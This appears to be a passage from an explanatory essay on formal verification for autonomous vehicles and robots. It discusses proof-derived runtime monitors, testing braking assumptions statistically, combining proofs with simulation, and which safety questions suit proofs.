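The theorem requires the estimated set to always contain the true state, but on data that Miao and colleagues had not used for training, it did so only 91.2% of the time. A car makes many observations on every trip, so the set probably missed the true state at least once on many of the trips that ended safely. The improvement may be due more to the caution of acting on the riskiest state than to the theorem.

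Missing an obstacle completely is a harder error to correct. An accurate contract would have to list "no vehicle" as a possible output even when a vehicle is close ahead. That output would then never prove that the road is clear, and a controller that moved only with such proof could not drive at all. The usual remedy is to add a second sensor that fails in different conditions.

### Monitors derived from proofs

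Engineers can also check assumptions while the machine runs. Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, turns a proof into a runtime monitor. At short intervals, the monitor checks whether the model allows the change from the last measured state to the new one, given the controller's command. Mitsch and colleagues describe how to derive such monitors from their proofs about ground robots.

In the braking model, disturbances lie between 0 and 1, so full braking must reduce the speed by 0.5 to 0.6 meters per second in every tenth of a second. A drop from 10 to 9.45 in that time is consistent with the model, but a drop to only 9.7 is too small for any permitted disturbance to account for, so the proof no longer applies to this trip. The monitor then switches to a fallback action, such as braking to a stop. The fallback is reliable only if the real machine doesn't differ too much from the model.

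Farrell and colleagues report that runtime monitors detected the faults that engineers deliberately introduced into the debris-grasping robot. But a correct alarm can still come too late. On the ice that lengthens the vehicle's stopping distance to 16.7 meters, the monitor detects the weak braking after a tenth of a second. If the obstacle is only 10 meters away, the alarm can't prevent the collision, because the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can.

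Measurement errors delay the alarm further. If each speed reading can be off by 0.1 meters per second, the monitor may need 0.3 seconds to confirm that something is wrong, and the vehicle covers almost 3 meters in that time.

Ice is especially difficult to detect because gentle braking works normally on it. The monitor detects nothing unusual until the vehicle brakes hard, which happens mostly in emergencies. Engineers can have the vehicle test its brakes by braking hard for a moment when the road around it is clear, or they can lower its top speed in freezing weather. If the test shows that braking is weak, the vehicle can drive more slowly for the rest of the trip.

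Perception errors are even harder for a monitor to detect. Alur and colleagues point out that runtime monitoring is limited because the true state is not available during operation. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the measured state contains no pedestrian, and all the data the monitor receives may fit the model.

Such checks are still uncommon in research. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers. Of these, 130 used model checking, in which a program explores the possible states of a model, and only 24 used runtime verification, though its use has grown substantially since 2013.

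### Testing assumptions instead of counting accidents

Once a proof shows how collisions depend on braking, testers can measure the brakes instead of waiting for collisions. Suppose a vehicle needs its full braking power once in 10,000 miles, and its maker wants no more than one collision caused by weak brakes in 10 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, testing this directly takes 30 million miles of driving without such a collision.

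With the proof, the maker still has to show that the brakes fall short of 5 meters per second squared in fewer than one hard stop in 1,000. That takes about 3,000 hard stops without a shortfall, which a team could do on a test track in a month at 100 a day. The maker also has to estimate how often the vehicle needs to brake hard. A million miles of driving would include about 100 hard stops, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%. The proof therefore reduces the driving needed from 30 million miles to about one million.

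Each test stop also provides more information than a trip without a collision, which is recorded as zero collisions whether the vehicle stopped with 5 meters to spare or 5 centimeters. By measuring deceleration, a tester can see how close the brakes came to the limit and whether they are getting worse.

Pedestrians' speeds are similarly easy to measure. A camera beside a street can record thousands of people in a day without putting any of them at risk. If none of 3,000 people exceeds the assumed top speed, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians exceeds it.

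These savings are real only under certain conditions. The riskiest step is multiplying the two rates in the braking example, which assumes that weak braking is no more common in emergencies than on the test track. If one emergency in ten happens on a slippery road, weak brakes cause a collision every 100,000 miles, 100 times as often as the maker intended. To avoid this error, testers must measure the brakes in the conditions in which emergencies happen. Multiplying the failure rates of backup programs leads to the same kind of error if the programs fail on the same inputs.

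The calculation also covers only collisions caused by weak brakes. Every other assumption adds its own failure rate, which is unknown if nobody has written the assumption down. Li and colleagues' survey suggests that the unwritten assumptions often concern sensors and perception. They recommend that researchers state limits on sensor noise, delays and lost readings, and the minimum share of critical objects the software must detect. Researchers should also report how the guarantee changes as sensing and detection get worse. Testers would then know what to measure and how accurately.

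Testing assumptions saves a great deal of work for brakes, motors and reaction times, but may save little for camera-based perception. To show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million, testers need about 3 million encounters without a miss, and a proof about the controller does not reduce that number. For each encounter, they must also know from another source that a pedestrian was there.

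### Combining proofs with statistics

ScenicProver, the software that Vin and colleagues developed, calculates what a mixture of proofs, tests and assumptions establishes about a whole system. Their main example is a simulated car that must brake automatically to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. It has three distance sensors:

- The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough.
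- The laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow in the air.
- The camera has no guarantee.

The car uses the middle of the three readings. If two readings are within a given error of the true value, the middle one must be too, however wrong the third is. Vin and colleagues proved this, and their proof covers the 35% of situations in which both manufacturers' guarantees apply. They could then spend all their simulation time on the other 65%. For the brakes, they assumed that separate tests had shown adequate performance in at least 99% of cases.

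Eight hours of simulation with the combined method showed, with 99.8% confidence, that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a lower bound of only 91.55%, which the combined method passed within 15 minutes. For the drone flying along a wall, the proof covered 53% of situations, and the result rose from 99.61% to 99.81%.

These gains are useful but limited. The possible failure rate fell by 36% for the car and by about half for the drone, roughly in line with the share of situations that each proof covered. If that pattern holds, a proof would have to cover 99.9% of situations to reduce the possible failure rate a thousandfold. Vin and colleagues also assumed that the manufacturers' guarantees hold instead of testing them, and left the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

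He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose a similar combination as the general standard for cars and robots. Some of them also worked on the simulated traffic trained to make dangerous maneuvers. They argue that proving a complex system safe in every situation takes too much computation and makes the system too cautious, and that nobody has done this for a self-driving car. They also reject relying on simulation alone, because a simulator that differs from reality can seriously underestimate the risk.

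Their alternative is to prove that the overall probability of failure is below a threshold θ, and to lower θ as the system improves. They cite thresholds of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft and one in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. Engineers first identify a region of situations in which they can prove the system safe. Outside it, they must show that:

measured failure rate + sampling error + system error + environment error < θ

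The sampling error comes from running only a limited number of simulations. The system error is how much the failure rate changes because the simulated machine differs from the real one, and the environment error is how much it changes because the simulated surroundings differ from the real ones.

The last term, the environment error, can be much larger than the measured failure rate. If the delivery robot's engineers calculate a collision rate of one in a million but underestimate tenfold how often pedestrians step out without looking, the environment error is nine in a million. The engineers can't calculate this error without knowing how often pedestrians actually step out. He and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate and reduce such errors but acknowledge that this is difficult.

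Their formula also has no term for a mistaken assumption inside the proved region. If the proof assumes good braking and the road is icy, the failure rate there is not zero. Their proposal is a roadmap that they have not yet carried out for a car. Its main merit is that it requires engineers to quantify the difference between the model and the world, which they can leave out if they use only a proof or a simulation.

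### Which questions suit a proof

Researchers who want a proof first can fairly answer the objection about assumptions by pointing out that tests depend on them too. A clean driving record predicts future safety only if the roads, the software and other people's behavior stay much the same, but testers don't have to write down that assumption before they start. By contrast, researchers can't complete a proof about braking in a theorem prover without entering a minimum braking force. Mitsch and colleagues add that their models leave many details open, so a better sensor or a faster algorithm doesn't necessarily require a new proof.

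This is a strong argument for attempting proofs early. It is a weaker argument for forbidding deployment until a proof exists, because the assumptions about perception are the hardest for engineers to check in advance. A regulator could reasonably demand a proof that a car's emergency braking logic is correct, but a proof that the whole car is safe would need a perception contract that holds on every street and in all weather, and nobody knows how to establish one.

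In their report on a June 2024 workshop where 30 specialists discussed autonomous systems, Farrell and colleagues recommend first asking which questions formal methods are best suited to answer, rather than assuming these methods are always the solution. They suggest that proofs may give strong guarantees about selected components or decision-making layers, and elsewhere may be most useful alongside testing, simulation and monitoring. They see the clearest successes so far in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can control what comes near the robot.

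In one example, a robot hands a table leg to a person who is assembling the table. The handover is safe only if the person is looking at the leg, has a hand in the right place and is gripping firmly enough. Researchers studied the handover with formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used the results of each method to correct the models or requirements used in the others. For instance, if an experiment shows that a model of human behavior is wrong, the researchers can correct the model and repeat the proof.

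Farrell and colleagues consider it an open question how to combine results from different methods into a single level of confidence. They also ask whether those methods, when applied to the same system, check the same property. A proof that a robot is never moving at the moment of contact and a test that counts injuries cover different events, so engineers can't simply add the two results.
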